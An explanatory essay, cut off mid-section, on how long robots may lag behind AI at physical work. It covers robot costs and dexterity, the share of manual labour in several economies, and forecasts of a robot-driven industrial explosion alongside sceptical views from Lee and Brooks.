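# If robots lag behind AI: what happens to physical industries

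## What it means for robots to lag behind AI

Cognitive work is work a person can do entirely through a computer, such as design, planning, research and writing. Physical work needs a body or a machine to move, shape or handle things. AI has caught up with people at much cognitive work, while robots still struggle with ordinary manual jobs. How long that gap lasts will affect how fast economies grow and which kinds of work people keep.

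By the end of 2026 the gap between AI and robots was very wide. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood for 167 years. Working with Claude, the company's AI model, Alpöge produced 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Two independent groups confirmed the result the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

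In a Chinese workshop that makes wheel-hub bearings, about a dozen humanoid robots (general-purpose robots with arms and a roughly human shape, on legs or wheels) load parts into machines. Each loading takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds and a skilled worker about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*.

AI's results in mathematics somewhat overstate its ability at other cognitive work, because software can check a proof quickly and with certainty, and few office tasks can be checked that way. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. So AI does not yet match people at every kind of cognitive work, though it is far closer to doing so than robots are to matching a warehouse worker.

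### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's "perception and mobility" would be difficult or impossible. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox, and people often repeat it as a general rule that what is hard for humans is easy for machines, and vice versa.

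Moravec's paradox is weak as a general rule. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that nobody has ever tested it. A fair test would sample tasks of every sort and plot their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, leaving out the thousands that are easy for both, such as measuring an image's brightness, and the many that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs. Without those tasks, a negative correlation is bound to appear in what remains.

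Moravec's two examples, perception and mobility, are also out of date. Machine perception improved abruptly around 2012, when deep learning made computers good at recognising objects. Mobility has since improved too. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reported that the humanoid Tien Kung Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds at robot games in China that year, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. Sprinting down a clear track is very different from carrying plasterboard up a half-finished staircase, but it is now hard to argue that machines cannot move well on legs. Handling objects, which Moravec's sentence did not mention, is still difficult.

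Moravec explained the pattern by evolution. Animals have had roughly a billion years to refine sensing and movement, while people have practised abstract thought for perhaps 100,000, so he argued that abstract thought is less developed and easier to copy. If that were right, machines would acquire the newest skills first. But they learned to recognise objects, an ancient skill, more than ten years before they could do research mathematics. Narayanan doubts the explanation for a different reason. Human reasoning may depend on all the older abilities, in which case abstract thought is not a separate, simpler skill that machines could copy. Moravec's remark that people are so good at seeing and moving that they make it look easy still holds, and it is enough reason to distrust intuitions about which manual jobs will be easy to automate.

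A shortage of training data explains more of the lag. Language models learn from text that people had already put on the internet, but nobody had been recording the forces people apply with their fingertips. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) puts the training text of one large language model at 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest datasets for robots at about a million episodes, each a record of one task from start to finish. The units differ, so the ratio means little. According to City News Service, a basic general-purpose robot model typically needs tens of millions of hours of real interaction, but only about 500,000 usable hours exist worldwide, a shortfall of at least twentyfold. Simulated practice is cheaper but fills only part of the gap, because simulators miss details such as oil on the floor and changing light.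 However, robots produce the missing data as they work, which weakens the case for a very long lag. Ten thousand robots each running 2,000 hours a year would log 20 million hours annually, though most of those hours might show the same few motions.

Time pressure is also a problem for robots, though a narrower one. A model can abandon a failed proof and start again, but a robot arm has to stop almost at once if someone steps in front of it. Robots therefore need real-time computing, which delivers each answer within a fixed deadline. The sprint record suggests that controlling a body quickly is no longer a problem in itself. It is plausibly harder to run the large, slow models that interpret a scene within the same deadline. Whether hands and touch sensors are a deeper obstacle than any of these is a separate dispute.

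### What "five years behind" can mean

The lag is the time between AI matching people at nearly all cognitive work and robots matching them at nearly all physical work at a competitive cost. Common definitions of advanced AI allow for such a gap. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adopts a definition of artificial general intelligence that requires performance of at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of "non-physical tasks", which AI could meet even if no capable robots existed.

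Forecasts that robots are "five years behind" are hard to compare because they may refer to when robots can do a job at all, when they can do it reliably, when they can do it cheaply, when manufacturers have built them in large numbers, or when businesses have put them to work.

Humanoid robots can already do at least one job in a car plant. A humanoid from the American firm Figure AI spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, setting parts into welding fixtures, and helped build more than 30,000 cars, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026). City News Service estimates that humanoids are at least eight years away from doing wiring-harness work, welding, painting and polishing in car plants, although fixed robot arms have long done some of this work.

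Making a robot reliable takes longer than a demonstration suggests. The robots in the bearing workshop needed about 15,000 practice grasps, and they now succeed a little more than 98 percent of the time. At their loading speed, a 2 percent failure rate would still mean a fumble about every half hour, and someone has to be close enough to deal with it.

The cost of replacing a worker with robots depends on their speed as well as their price. The average humanoid sold for as much as $200,000 in 2024, according to Stanford University. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that the Walker S2, made by UBTech of Shenzhen, is 30 to 50 percent as productive as a human worker. At 40 percent, a factory would need two and a half robots to replace one person, at a cost of $500,000. The median American worker in transport and material moving earns $44,350 a year,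 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Top skills by major occupational group*, so the robots would cost about eleven years of one worker's pay, or nearly four years of three workers' pay if they covered three shifts. Power, repairs and supervision would be extra. But if the price halved and the speed doubled, robots covering three shifts would pay for themselves in under a year.

Robots also have to be built. City News Service expects Chinese shipments of humanoids to rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026, far fewer than the 14 million jobs in transport and material moving in the United States alone.

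Robots may also stand idle after they are built. In December 2026 Vedomosti described the humanoids in factories as mostly test projects. The Chinese maker AGIBOT has proposed measuring useful work by multiplying the number of active robots by the hours they work unaided and by their output relative to a benchmark, as PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* explains. Shortfalls therefore compound. If the benchmark is a human worker's pace, a thousand robots that run for half a worker's hours at 40 percent of that pace do the work of 200 people. The robots in the bearing workshop, for example, logged around 1,000 hours and 60,000 parts in a year. That is one part a minute, which suggests that the 1,000 hours are the whole group's total, or about two working weeks per robot.

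A forecaster who predicts a five-year lag in ability expects a machine that can do the job five years after AI masters office work, though workers might not notice it for another decade. A five-year lag in use would require engineers to also perfect the machine, cut its price and build the plants to make it by the million within those same five years. History suggests that ability can come long before widespread use. Waymo began testing driverless cars on public roads more than 15 years ago, and electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories, according to *AI as Normal Technology*. Strictly, the lag ends once robots are good enough and cheap enough to compete with people, so it doesn't include the years it takes to build them and put them to work.

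### How much of the economy is physical

Official statistics sort jobs by occupation and industry, so any figure for physical work depends on which jobs one includes. In the United States, seven occupational groups are clearly manual: food preparation, cleaning and grounds maintenance, farming, construction, repair, factory production, and transport and material moving. They held 57 million of the country's 170 million jobs in 2025, or 34 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most of these jobs pay less than average. Multiplying each group's jobs by its median wage puts their share of all pay at about 25 percent, a rough guide to what their labour contributes to output. Adding health-care support, personal care and protective services such as policing raises the shares to 44 percent of jobs and 32 percent of pay.

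Those shares leave out the physical part of everyone else's job. Nurses lift patients as well as updating charts, and shop assistants stack shelves as well as doing the accounts. Only 14.7 percent of American workers could telework in 2025, and the average worker spent 55.1 percent of the day standing, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey*. In the Bureau's *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024), 53 percent of workers had jobs that occasionally required fine manipulation, as did 28 percent of office and administrative staff. A third is therefore closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on the share of jobs that involve physical work.

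Agriculture employed 39.1 percent of Rwanda's workers in 2025 and industry 16.5 percent, according to the National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda's *Labour Force Survey Annual Report 2025* (2026). The survey does not count as employed about 1.5 million more people who grow food mainly for their own households. Including them raises agriculture's share to about 54 percent. The country's labour-market database, Rwanda LMIS, sorts workers by occupation. Half are in elementary occupations, which include labourers, porters and cleaners. Adding craft workers, skilled farmers and machine operators brings the total to 70 percent of the workforce, twice the American share. These workers' share of national output must be smaller than 70 percent, since casual farm labour earns so little. Rwanda is not unusual among poorer countries. In India, agriculture, manufacturing and construction together employed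 67 percent of workers in 2025, according to survey figures in Outlook Money's *Unemployment dips marginally to 3 per cent in 2025*.

A lag therefore leaves a larger share of work untouched in Rwanda than in America. It may also last longer there, because robots have to cost less than local wages to be competitive, and a robot that is cheaper than a warehouse worker in Ohio can still cost far more than a farm labourer outside Kigali.

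### Three lengths of lag and three views

The lag could plausibly last anywhere from a few years to a working lifetime, so it helps to define three cases. In each, the lag starts when AI matches people at nearly all cognitive work.

In the short case, the lag is about 3 years. Some companies plan as though robots will be ready soon. UBTech wants its robots to reach 80 percent of human productivity by 2027, and Samsung plans to fully or almost fully automate its factories worldwide by 2030, with humanoids on the assembly lines, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Vedomosti. These are the companies' own targets, and they concern factories, where engineers have more control over the surroundings than they would on a roof or in a hospital ward. Three years is shorter than many apprenticeships, so hardly anyone could retrain for manual work in time to benefit from the lag.

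A middle case of 10 to 15 years fits better with the estimate that humanoids are at least eight years from doing the harder jobs in a car plant, because a building site is much less orderly than a car plant. A young person could learn a trade and earn from it for some years, but not until retirement. In the long case the lag is 30 years or more, which is most of a career and somewhat less time than electricity took to displace steam.

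There are three views of what happens next. The first is that robots will follow AI quickly, because AI will help to design and run them, and that industry will then double about every year. The second is that robot bodies will trail AI by decades, however good the software becomes. The third, which is more about growth than about robots, is that any necessary physical work that still depends on people will limit growth, whatever AI can think of. This view is compatible with a lag of almost any length.

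## The case for rapid industrial growth driven by robots

The prediction that industry will double about every year rests on the observation that factories can make every input to production except workers. A company can always buy more machines, but eventually it has nobody to run them, and each extra machine is worth less than the last. If machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, that limit would disappear. Companies could put their output back into new factories and robots, which would produce still more, and growth would compound. Its speed would depend on how long the whole system of mines, power stations, factories and robots took to build a copy of itself.

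Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made this argument in two long interviews, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023) and 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024). Davidson and Hadshar (2025) put rough numbers on it in *The Industrial Explosion*. They called the process an industrial explosion, a phrase that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* had used two months earlier. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, supports the argument with official American statistics.

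Much of this is ordinary economics. In textbook growth models the number of workers is more or less fixed, so investors add machinery until the return is too low to justify more saving. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the same models produce very fast growth once investors can buy labour as well as machinery. The argument also does not depend on new inventions. Binder says the usual view among economists, that a rich country needs new ideas to keep growing, is true only where nobody can build more workers. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be no one to staff many more factories.

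### How soon a robot would repay its cost

Suppose a robot costs $30,000 to make and does work that an employer would pay a person $30 an hour to do. It repays its cost after 1,000 hours. Running nonstop, it would reach that point in six weeks and do about $260,000 worth of work in a year (8,760 hours). Binder bases the $30,000 figure on the robot's parts, since a humanoid uses metal, motors, batteries and electronics much as a car does. Tesla reportedly hopes to sell its Optimus robot for $20,000.

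Today's robots are far from this. A robot at the 2024 price of about $200,000, working at 40 percent of a person's pace, would need nearly two years of non-stop work to pay for itself. The low price is the easier part of Binder's assumption to believe, since carmakers already sell more than a tonne of machinery for about $30,000. It is much less certain that the robot could do whatever a $30-an-hour worker does.

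Davidson and Hadshar assume a higher cost of $100,000 to make a robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, and they assume the robot would produce six times as much as a worker. Working day and night would triple its output, and AI would double that again by directing it as skilfully as the best workers. The robot would then do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months.

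Davidson and Hadshar then explain why the number of robots could not double in five months. The $100,000 price of a robot includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If robots are to double in two years, new factories must also repay their cost in two years, which raises the factory's share of each robot's cost fivefold. Even if that share were the whole price, a robot would then cost $500,000, roughly equal to the $480,000 worth of work it would do in two years. Factories also take a year or two to build at present, and a five-month doubling would require building them in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year or less by assuming that half of a robot's cost is pay for engineers, managers and other office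 staff whom AI would replace.

Shulman's estimates are similar. A $50,000 robot that did a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year would repay its cost in months. Recovering a factory's cost in one year instead of ten would raise capital costs about tenfold, but Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that savings from mass production and expert AI supervision could offset the increase. The number of robots could then double in less than a year.

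The payback time shows how much investors would gain from the first robots, while people still earned $30 an hour for the same work, but it doesn't show how fast industry could grow. As robots multiplied, that wage would fall and each new robot would bring in less money. The speed of physical growth depends on how much steel, power and machine time it takes to make a robot and everything else its makers need.

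Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on a cruder comparison, which divides the value of manufacturers' buildings and equipment by the value they add in a year. American manufacturers held $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, so they would need about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. They call their note rough, and it gives different estimates of the first doubling times, around a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The comparison also leaves out most of what a factory depends on. A robot plant needs steelworks, which need mines and power stations, and if all of these have to grow together, their capital counts too.

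### Measuring the whole supply chain

Input-output tables are official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry. By combining these tables with figures for how much equipment each industry holds and how quickly it wears out, economists can calculate an economy's maximum growth rate, which is how fast it can grow if it reinvests all its output. This is also called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to calculate it.

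An imaginary economy with two industries, machines and energy, shows the method. The machine industry needs a stock of 1 machine and 0.25 units of energy a year to make one machine a year. The energy industry needs a stock of 2 machines to make one unit of energy a year. Nothing wears out. For every machine it makes per year, this economy therefore needs 1 machine in the machine industry and 0.5 (0.25 times 2) in the energy industry, or 1.5 in all. A stock of 1.5 machines adds 1 machine a year, so the stock grows at a rate of 1/1.5, or 0.67, a year. This rate is continuous, meaning new machines start making more machines immediately. The stock doubles in about a year, which is 0.69 (the natural log of 2) divided by 0.67.

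If making machines took no energy, each machine would add one more a year. The growth rate would be 1.0 and the doubling time about eight months. Wear is subtracted from the growth rate, so if a tenth of the machines wore out each year, a growth rate of 0.67 would fall to 0.57.

The same calculation works for hundreds of industries. Let x be the list of their yearly outputs. For each unit of output, let A be the goods they use up, D the goods that replace worn-out equipment, and K the equipment they have to hold. If the economy reinvests everything and grows at rate g, then x = Ax + Dx + gKx. Only one value of g satisfies this equation with every industry's output above zero, and that is the maximum growth rate.

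In an earlier series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder solved this equation for the United States, using 2017 tables covering 398 sectors. The capital total, about $34 trillion, includes roads, water systems and public power stations as well as private factories. Binder then added a sector that makes robots and one that runs data centres, and gave every industry enough robots and computing to replace its workers. Each robot costs $30,000 and, because it runs day and night, replaces about four full-time workers. All other production methods stay as they were in 2017.

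The table below shows the results. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it. "Round the clock" means wartime-style shifts in every plant, with realistic stops for maintenance.

| Costs included | Growth per year, usual hours | Growth per year, round the clock | Doubling time, round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
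| More expensive mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building and installing | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Paying for robots and computing slows growth very little. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4 percent of output and data centres 0.5 percent. Even if robots cost $300,000 each and computing were ten times as expensive, an economy running round the clock would still grow at a rate of 0.46 a year, doubling output every 18 months, before the costs in the later rows. The argument therefore depends much less on the price of robots than on whether they can do the work.

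An economy growing this fast would look very different from America's. Construction would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output, and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent. Most of the growing output would be metal, machines and buildings, and a doubling of physical output would not mean that people were living twice as well. Binder does not convert this output into GDP, because prices would change so much.

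The last row of the table depends on how much people save. Binder takes the saving rate from a standard model in which people choose between consuming now and consuming more later. Returns on saving are so high in a fast-growing economy that people in the model reinvest more than half of what they produce, far more than anyone does now. If they reinvested only a fifth, after replacing worn-out equipment, output would still grow roughly 12% a year, doubling about every six years, compared with about every 15 years for the world economy today.

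*The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that competition could lead to high saving. If two countries start equal, and one reinvests all its output while the other reinvests half, the first will produce twice as much after two years. Military rivals might well save heavily for this reason. Saving could also be high because most income in an automated economy would go to the owners of machines, and rich people tend to save a larger share of their income than wage earners do. Voters in a peaceful democracy seem less likely to accept reinvesting half of their country's output.

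### The first few years

The maximum growth rate applies to an economy that already consists mostly of machinery, metals and construction. Today's economies mostly produce other things and would need time to change. Suppose the imaginary economy has 100 machines, of which 94 make consumer goods and only 6 make machines and energy. Those 6 produce new machines at a rate of 4 a year, so the total stock at first grows by 4 percent a year. If every new machine is used to make more machines and energy, that part of the economy grows at a rate of 0.67 a year, and the total reaches 200 after 4.3 years. It reaches 400 only 1.6 years later.

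Binder's model of the American transition projects a similar path. It covers 71 sectors and calculates the fastest route to rapid growth that leaves people consuming as much as they do today. Electricity generation would double in about four years and double again in another two. Energy is a useful guide to the size of the whole economy because every industry needs it, and it is slow to expand because power stations take so much capital. Machinery and metals would double within months, and robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. With less saving and longer building delays, the first doubling of energy could take nearly seven years.

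Those years might not feel like a time of abundance to most people. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and building workers, so physical goods would become more expensive. Factories might even hire more people while the boom lasted.

Four years may also be optimistic, because the model has a single planner who steers every industry towards growth from the first day. Real investors would take time to convince. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the leading chipmakers expand far more slowly than they could because they fear building plants that nobody will need. He expects enormous returns to overcome that caution, and they probably would eventually, but the first companies to build would still be taking a large risk.

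Binder's four years to the first doubling of energy output start when robots can do the work, so any lag adds to them. If robots trail AI by 3 years, energy output would first double about 7 years after AI matches people at cognitive work. With a lag of 30 years, it would take about 34.

### Faster methods and later stages

The production methods of 2017 suit an economy in which labour is expensive. Binder expects considerably faster growth once companies change them, counting only techniques that exist now or existed in the past. A company with no staff on site does not need offices, a payroll department or vehicles with driver's cabs. AI managers could bring average plants closer to the standard of the best. A machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, so manufacturers would build cheaper ones that wear out sooner. Companies could also return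 to methods that use more labour and less machinery. Binder estimates that these changes together would raise the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, which means a doubling time of four to eight months.

Returning to older methods could speed up growth because America's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947, as industry has replaced workers with machinery. In Binder's illustration, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers needs less capital per tonne than a 2017 mill with five. If robot labour were almost free, the 1947 mill would be the better one to copy. But robots would then have to do by hand the jobs that later machinery took over, so the fastest estimates depend even more on robots' skill at handling varied objects. The historical comparison also works for only 97 of the 398 sectors. The range of four to eight months is therefore less reliable than the estimate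 of about a year.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to keep accelerating after that, and they divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI-directed human labour, AI instructs people moment to moment as they do physical work. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories. In the third, nanotechnology, tiny machines build things on an atomic scale, and they multiply faster because small objects are quicker to make.

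Growth would speed up within the robot-factory stage because unit costs fall by some percentage, called the learning curve, each time cumulative production doubles. If robots and factories become twice as easy to make, their numbers can double in half the time. Davidson and Hadshar cite research suggesting that costs across the economy halve after about three doublings of cumulative production, a learning curve of 21 percent. They expect robot costs to halve after one to five doublings.

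Suppose the time output takes to double halves after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three eighteen months, and the three after that nine months. The total gets ever closer to six years but never exceeds it, so output would become infinite within six years. Something has to slow growth before then.

Davidson and Hadshar think energy would set the limit. They calculate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion robots, if each used as little power as a human body. That is at least a billion times the number of humanoids built by 2025. Extending the learning curve that far gives final doubling times from a few days to less than a second, depending on how steep the curve is. This range is too wide to be a useful forecast, and its lower end is impossible. Their conclusion that doublings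 could eventually take days or weeks relies more on the example of fruit flies, which have brains and bodies and can double their numbers in days.

Shulman uses the same kind of comparison, and Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, raised a good objection. Larger and more complicated organisms reproduce more slowly, so an economy with chip factories might take years to reproduce itself. Shulman agreed about the pattern but attributed much of it to food shortages. Breeders have produced chickens that grow far larger than an adult wild chicken in six weeks when given unlimited feed. Each generation of animals also has to learn everything afresh, whereas engineers can copy a trained AI into a new robot immediately.

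This answers only part of the objection, because chickens grow and reproduce without industrial processes such as refining silicon or forging turbine shafts. Shulman concedes that some of these processes, such as growing a crystal or cooling hot metal, might take a fixed time, but says none has so far looked like a serious obstacle. There is little reason to rely on the estimates of days or weeks, which come from analogy, whereas the estimates of about a year come from the records of real factories.

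### What the result assumes

All of these growth rates assume full automation, meaning that machines can do all the cognitive and physical work of production, including making more machines. They describe what would happen after the lag, so they can't be used to estimate how long the lag will last. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but argues that they are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) makes a similar point as a criticism, arguing that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. Binder also argues that if a few tasks still needed people, workers who had lost other jobs could do them until output had grown many times over.

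Even people who make this argument expect some lag. Davidson and Hadshar think machines will take over physical tasks later than cognitive ones, partly because physical tasks are more varied and data about them is expensive to collect. They also expect manufacturers to need years to make millions of humanoid robots after engineers have perfected the design. The number of robots in the world's factories most recently took six years to double.

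Binder also assumes that the United States has no foreign trade and makes everything by American methods. Ignoring trade is right for the world as a whole, but could be wrong in either direction for a single country. America could speed up its transition by buying machine tools abroad, but a foreign supplier of a vital part could also delay it. Binder repeated the calculation with coarser data for 18 countries, most of them rich, assuming free labour and usual working hours. Leaving out Britain and Ireland, whose figures are unreliable, the maximum growth rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54, so American methods are evidently not unusual. The comparison does not show what would happen to a country that lost access to imports.

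Governments would also have to allow growth on this scale. Wiblin suggests to Shulman that people whose incomes had multiplied in a few years might want to slow down and protect what they had. Shulman and Binder both reply that competition would make restraint hard to maintain, since a country that banned robot factories would soon face rivals with far more industry and weapons. Shulman contrasts this with nuclear power, which many countries restricted without losing much. France could not supply the world with cheap nuclear electricity, but one permissive country could build an automated economy and sell its products everywhere. The argument is convincing for military rivals but weaker for the first few years, when physical goods would be getting more expensive and voters would see new factories well before any new wealth.

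Whether the lag is short depends mostly on another of Binder's claims, that AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Binder reasons that remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, which require spatial reasoning, real-time control and a sense of how objects will move. AI with those skills would need only a body, and industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century. Shulman also treats controlling a robot as a cognitive task. In 2023 Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that hands were probably the scarcest part, largely because software wasn't good enough to make mass-producing them worthwhile.

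The inference from AI that can do remote work to capable robots is weaker than Binder suggests. Designing a gearbox doesn't require the sense of touch needed to tell that a bolt has gone in crooked, so AI might master the design and still struggle with the assembly. AI was already producing original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics while humanoid robots were still slow at loading bearing parts. Binder can fairly reply that current AI is far from doing every remote job, and mentions having tried and failed to automate their own.

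How long robots lag behind AI depends largely on whether remote jobs include steering a robot from another room, which a person can do through a computer. If steering robots counts, AI that can do every remote job can control robots by definition. But then AI won't have mastered remote work until it can control robots well, so the lag looks short only because we start measuring it later. If steering robots doesn't count, the lag could still be long.

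Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* offers a different reason to expect a short lag. It predicts that AI systems much more capable than people would take over research in many fields and soon solve robotics. This requires AI to be good at research, but doesn't require its design skill to carry over into manual skill. AI is already very good at some kinds of research. However, robotics research involves testing on real machines, so AI has to wait for the robot to finish each experiment, however quickly it can think of the next one.

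## The case that robots will trail by decades

Robots could trail AI by decades even if AI keeps improving quickly. A machine that replaces manual workers has to feel what it is holding, run for years without breaking down and handle unexpected situations. Better reasoning may not provide those abilities soon. The most detailed versions of this argument come from Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes Understanding AI, and Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built humanoids since 1992. Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so it competes for investors with the humanoid makers he criticises.

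### The forecasts

Lee made his case in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They disagreed about when to expect self-sufficient AI, meaning AI and machines that could maintain and expand themselves without human work. If a plague killed everyone, such a system would go on mining quartz, making chips, repairing power stations and building robots. Cotra had proposed this milestone in January 2026 because people keep arguing over whether AI already counts as "general".

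Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, makes the narrower forecast that the hands of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he also stands by an older, slightly more hopeful forecast of when dexterous hands will be generally available.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
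| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Possible within 5 years, more likely than not within 10 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Less than 10 percent likely within 20 years; median 50 years; 10 to 20 percent chance of never |
| Brooks | Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, and by 2040 "I hope" |

Self-sufficiency would come well after the lag ends, because it requires enough robots to run every mine and chip plant. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. He would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. Subtracting both periods from his median of 50 years leaves a lag of roughly 20 to 30 years. Cotra's ten years include every step, even building the factories, so the lag could last only a few years. But her confidence rests partly on a different route, in which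 very capable AI invents microscopic machines that copy themselves and never needs good robots.

### Touch and training data

Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that companies are collecting the wrong data. Tesla and Figure AI film people doing manual tasks and train robots to copy the movements. A film shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, some 1,000 of them at each fingertip, and the muscles and tendons also sense force. Roland Johansson of Umeå University filmed a woman who took seven seconds to take a match from a box and light it. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

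Brooks argues that machine learning needed more than a large number of examples to succeed with speech, images and language. In each case, engineers first put the data into a suitable form, using knowledge of how people hear, see or write. Speech software, for instance, starts from sound split into frequency bands, with methods that date back to efforts to fit more calls on a telephone wire. Nobody has developed ways to record, transmit and replay touch, so robot makers have nothing similar to build on. Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing. Current methods teach a robot to pick its next movement from its current sensor readings, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Since no laboratory has come close to real dexterity, he puts the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity more than ten years away.

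The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman did light the match. She had also learned the task with full feeling in her fingers and had no time to relearn it without that feeling. A reader of Brooks's site made a similar point and suggested that robots could rely on infrared, ultrasound and other senses that people lack. Driverless cars already use lidar, which measures distance with lasers, to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes. Brooks replied that he was arguing only against training on ordinary video.

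That narrows the argument considerably. Robot makers can add touch sensors, and a group at MIT has built a glove that lets a person control a robot hand while sensors in the hand record what it touches. Language models are also an awkward precedent for Brooks, who admits that he and most other researchers had expected machines to need experience of the world before they could use language well. Video alone may well not be enough, in which case some companies have wasted several years, but that doesn't mean collecting better data would take decades. Test results on robot hands and robot learning matter more here than either side's analogies.

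### Falls and wear

Walking robots can now outrun people, but they are dangerous to stand beside. According to Brooks, today's humanoids have stiff legs and keep their balance with bursts of power from strong motors. If a robot falls, that energy can swing a metal leg into someone nearby. The danger rises steeply with size. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much, so it needs eight times the energy to make the same movements. Its fall releases about sixteen times as much energy, because the extra weight also starts twice as high. Brooks advises people to stay 3 metres away from a full-sized robot while it walks. An emergency stop button, which safety rules require on industrial robots, could make a balancing robot fall by cutting its power.

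Factories can easily protect people from falling robots by keeping them out of the robots' area. Someone who appeared to speak for Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, replied on Brooks's site that 24 months was a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave such an area and work among people, but Brooks was unconvinced. Robots can also use wheels, and Brooks expects most machines sold as humanoids to end up on them. Falls are therefore a better reason to expect a long wait for robots that climb stairs or lift patients than for robots in factories.

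Wear affects robots on wheels too. Lee imagines one that works for a week and then has to go back to the factory because an elbow motor has seized. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. Engineers can build an airliner but not an artificial bird that flies as efficiently as a real one and lands on a branch. Lee suspects that the human hand may be equally hard to copy in steel and plastic.

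A robot's hourly cost depends heavily on how long it lasts. A $30,000 robot that wore out after a week of non-stop work would cost about $180 an hour, six times the pay of a $30-an-hour worker. If it lasted 35,000 hours, it would cost less than a dollar an hour, before power and repairs. At least one robot has lasted that long. Brooks mentions a Sawyer, a legless robot from his former company Rethink Robotics, that was retired from an Oregon factory in late 2025 after 35,236 hours, or more than 17 years of one person's full-time work. Motors and joints can therefore be durable enough, but fingers are still a problem. As of 2025, Brooks knew of no jointed fingers with the strength and working life that industry needs, which is why most factory robots still use two-fingered grippers or suction cups. Worn fingers will matter less once robots can replace them on other robots.

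### Rare problems and unwritten knowledge

Lee also argues that the last one percent of a job can take longer to automate than the first 99. Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's software handled about 99 percent of situations correctly, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent, which meant cutting failures to a hundredth. Lee therefore expects companies to buy cheap, specialised machines that do most of a job and to hire people for the rest, such as carrying boxes of parts to the robot, unloading the self-driving lorry or crawling under a house to connect a cable.

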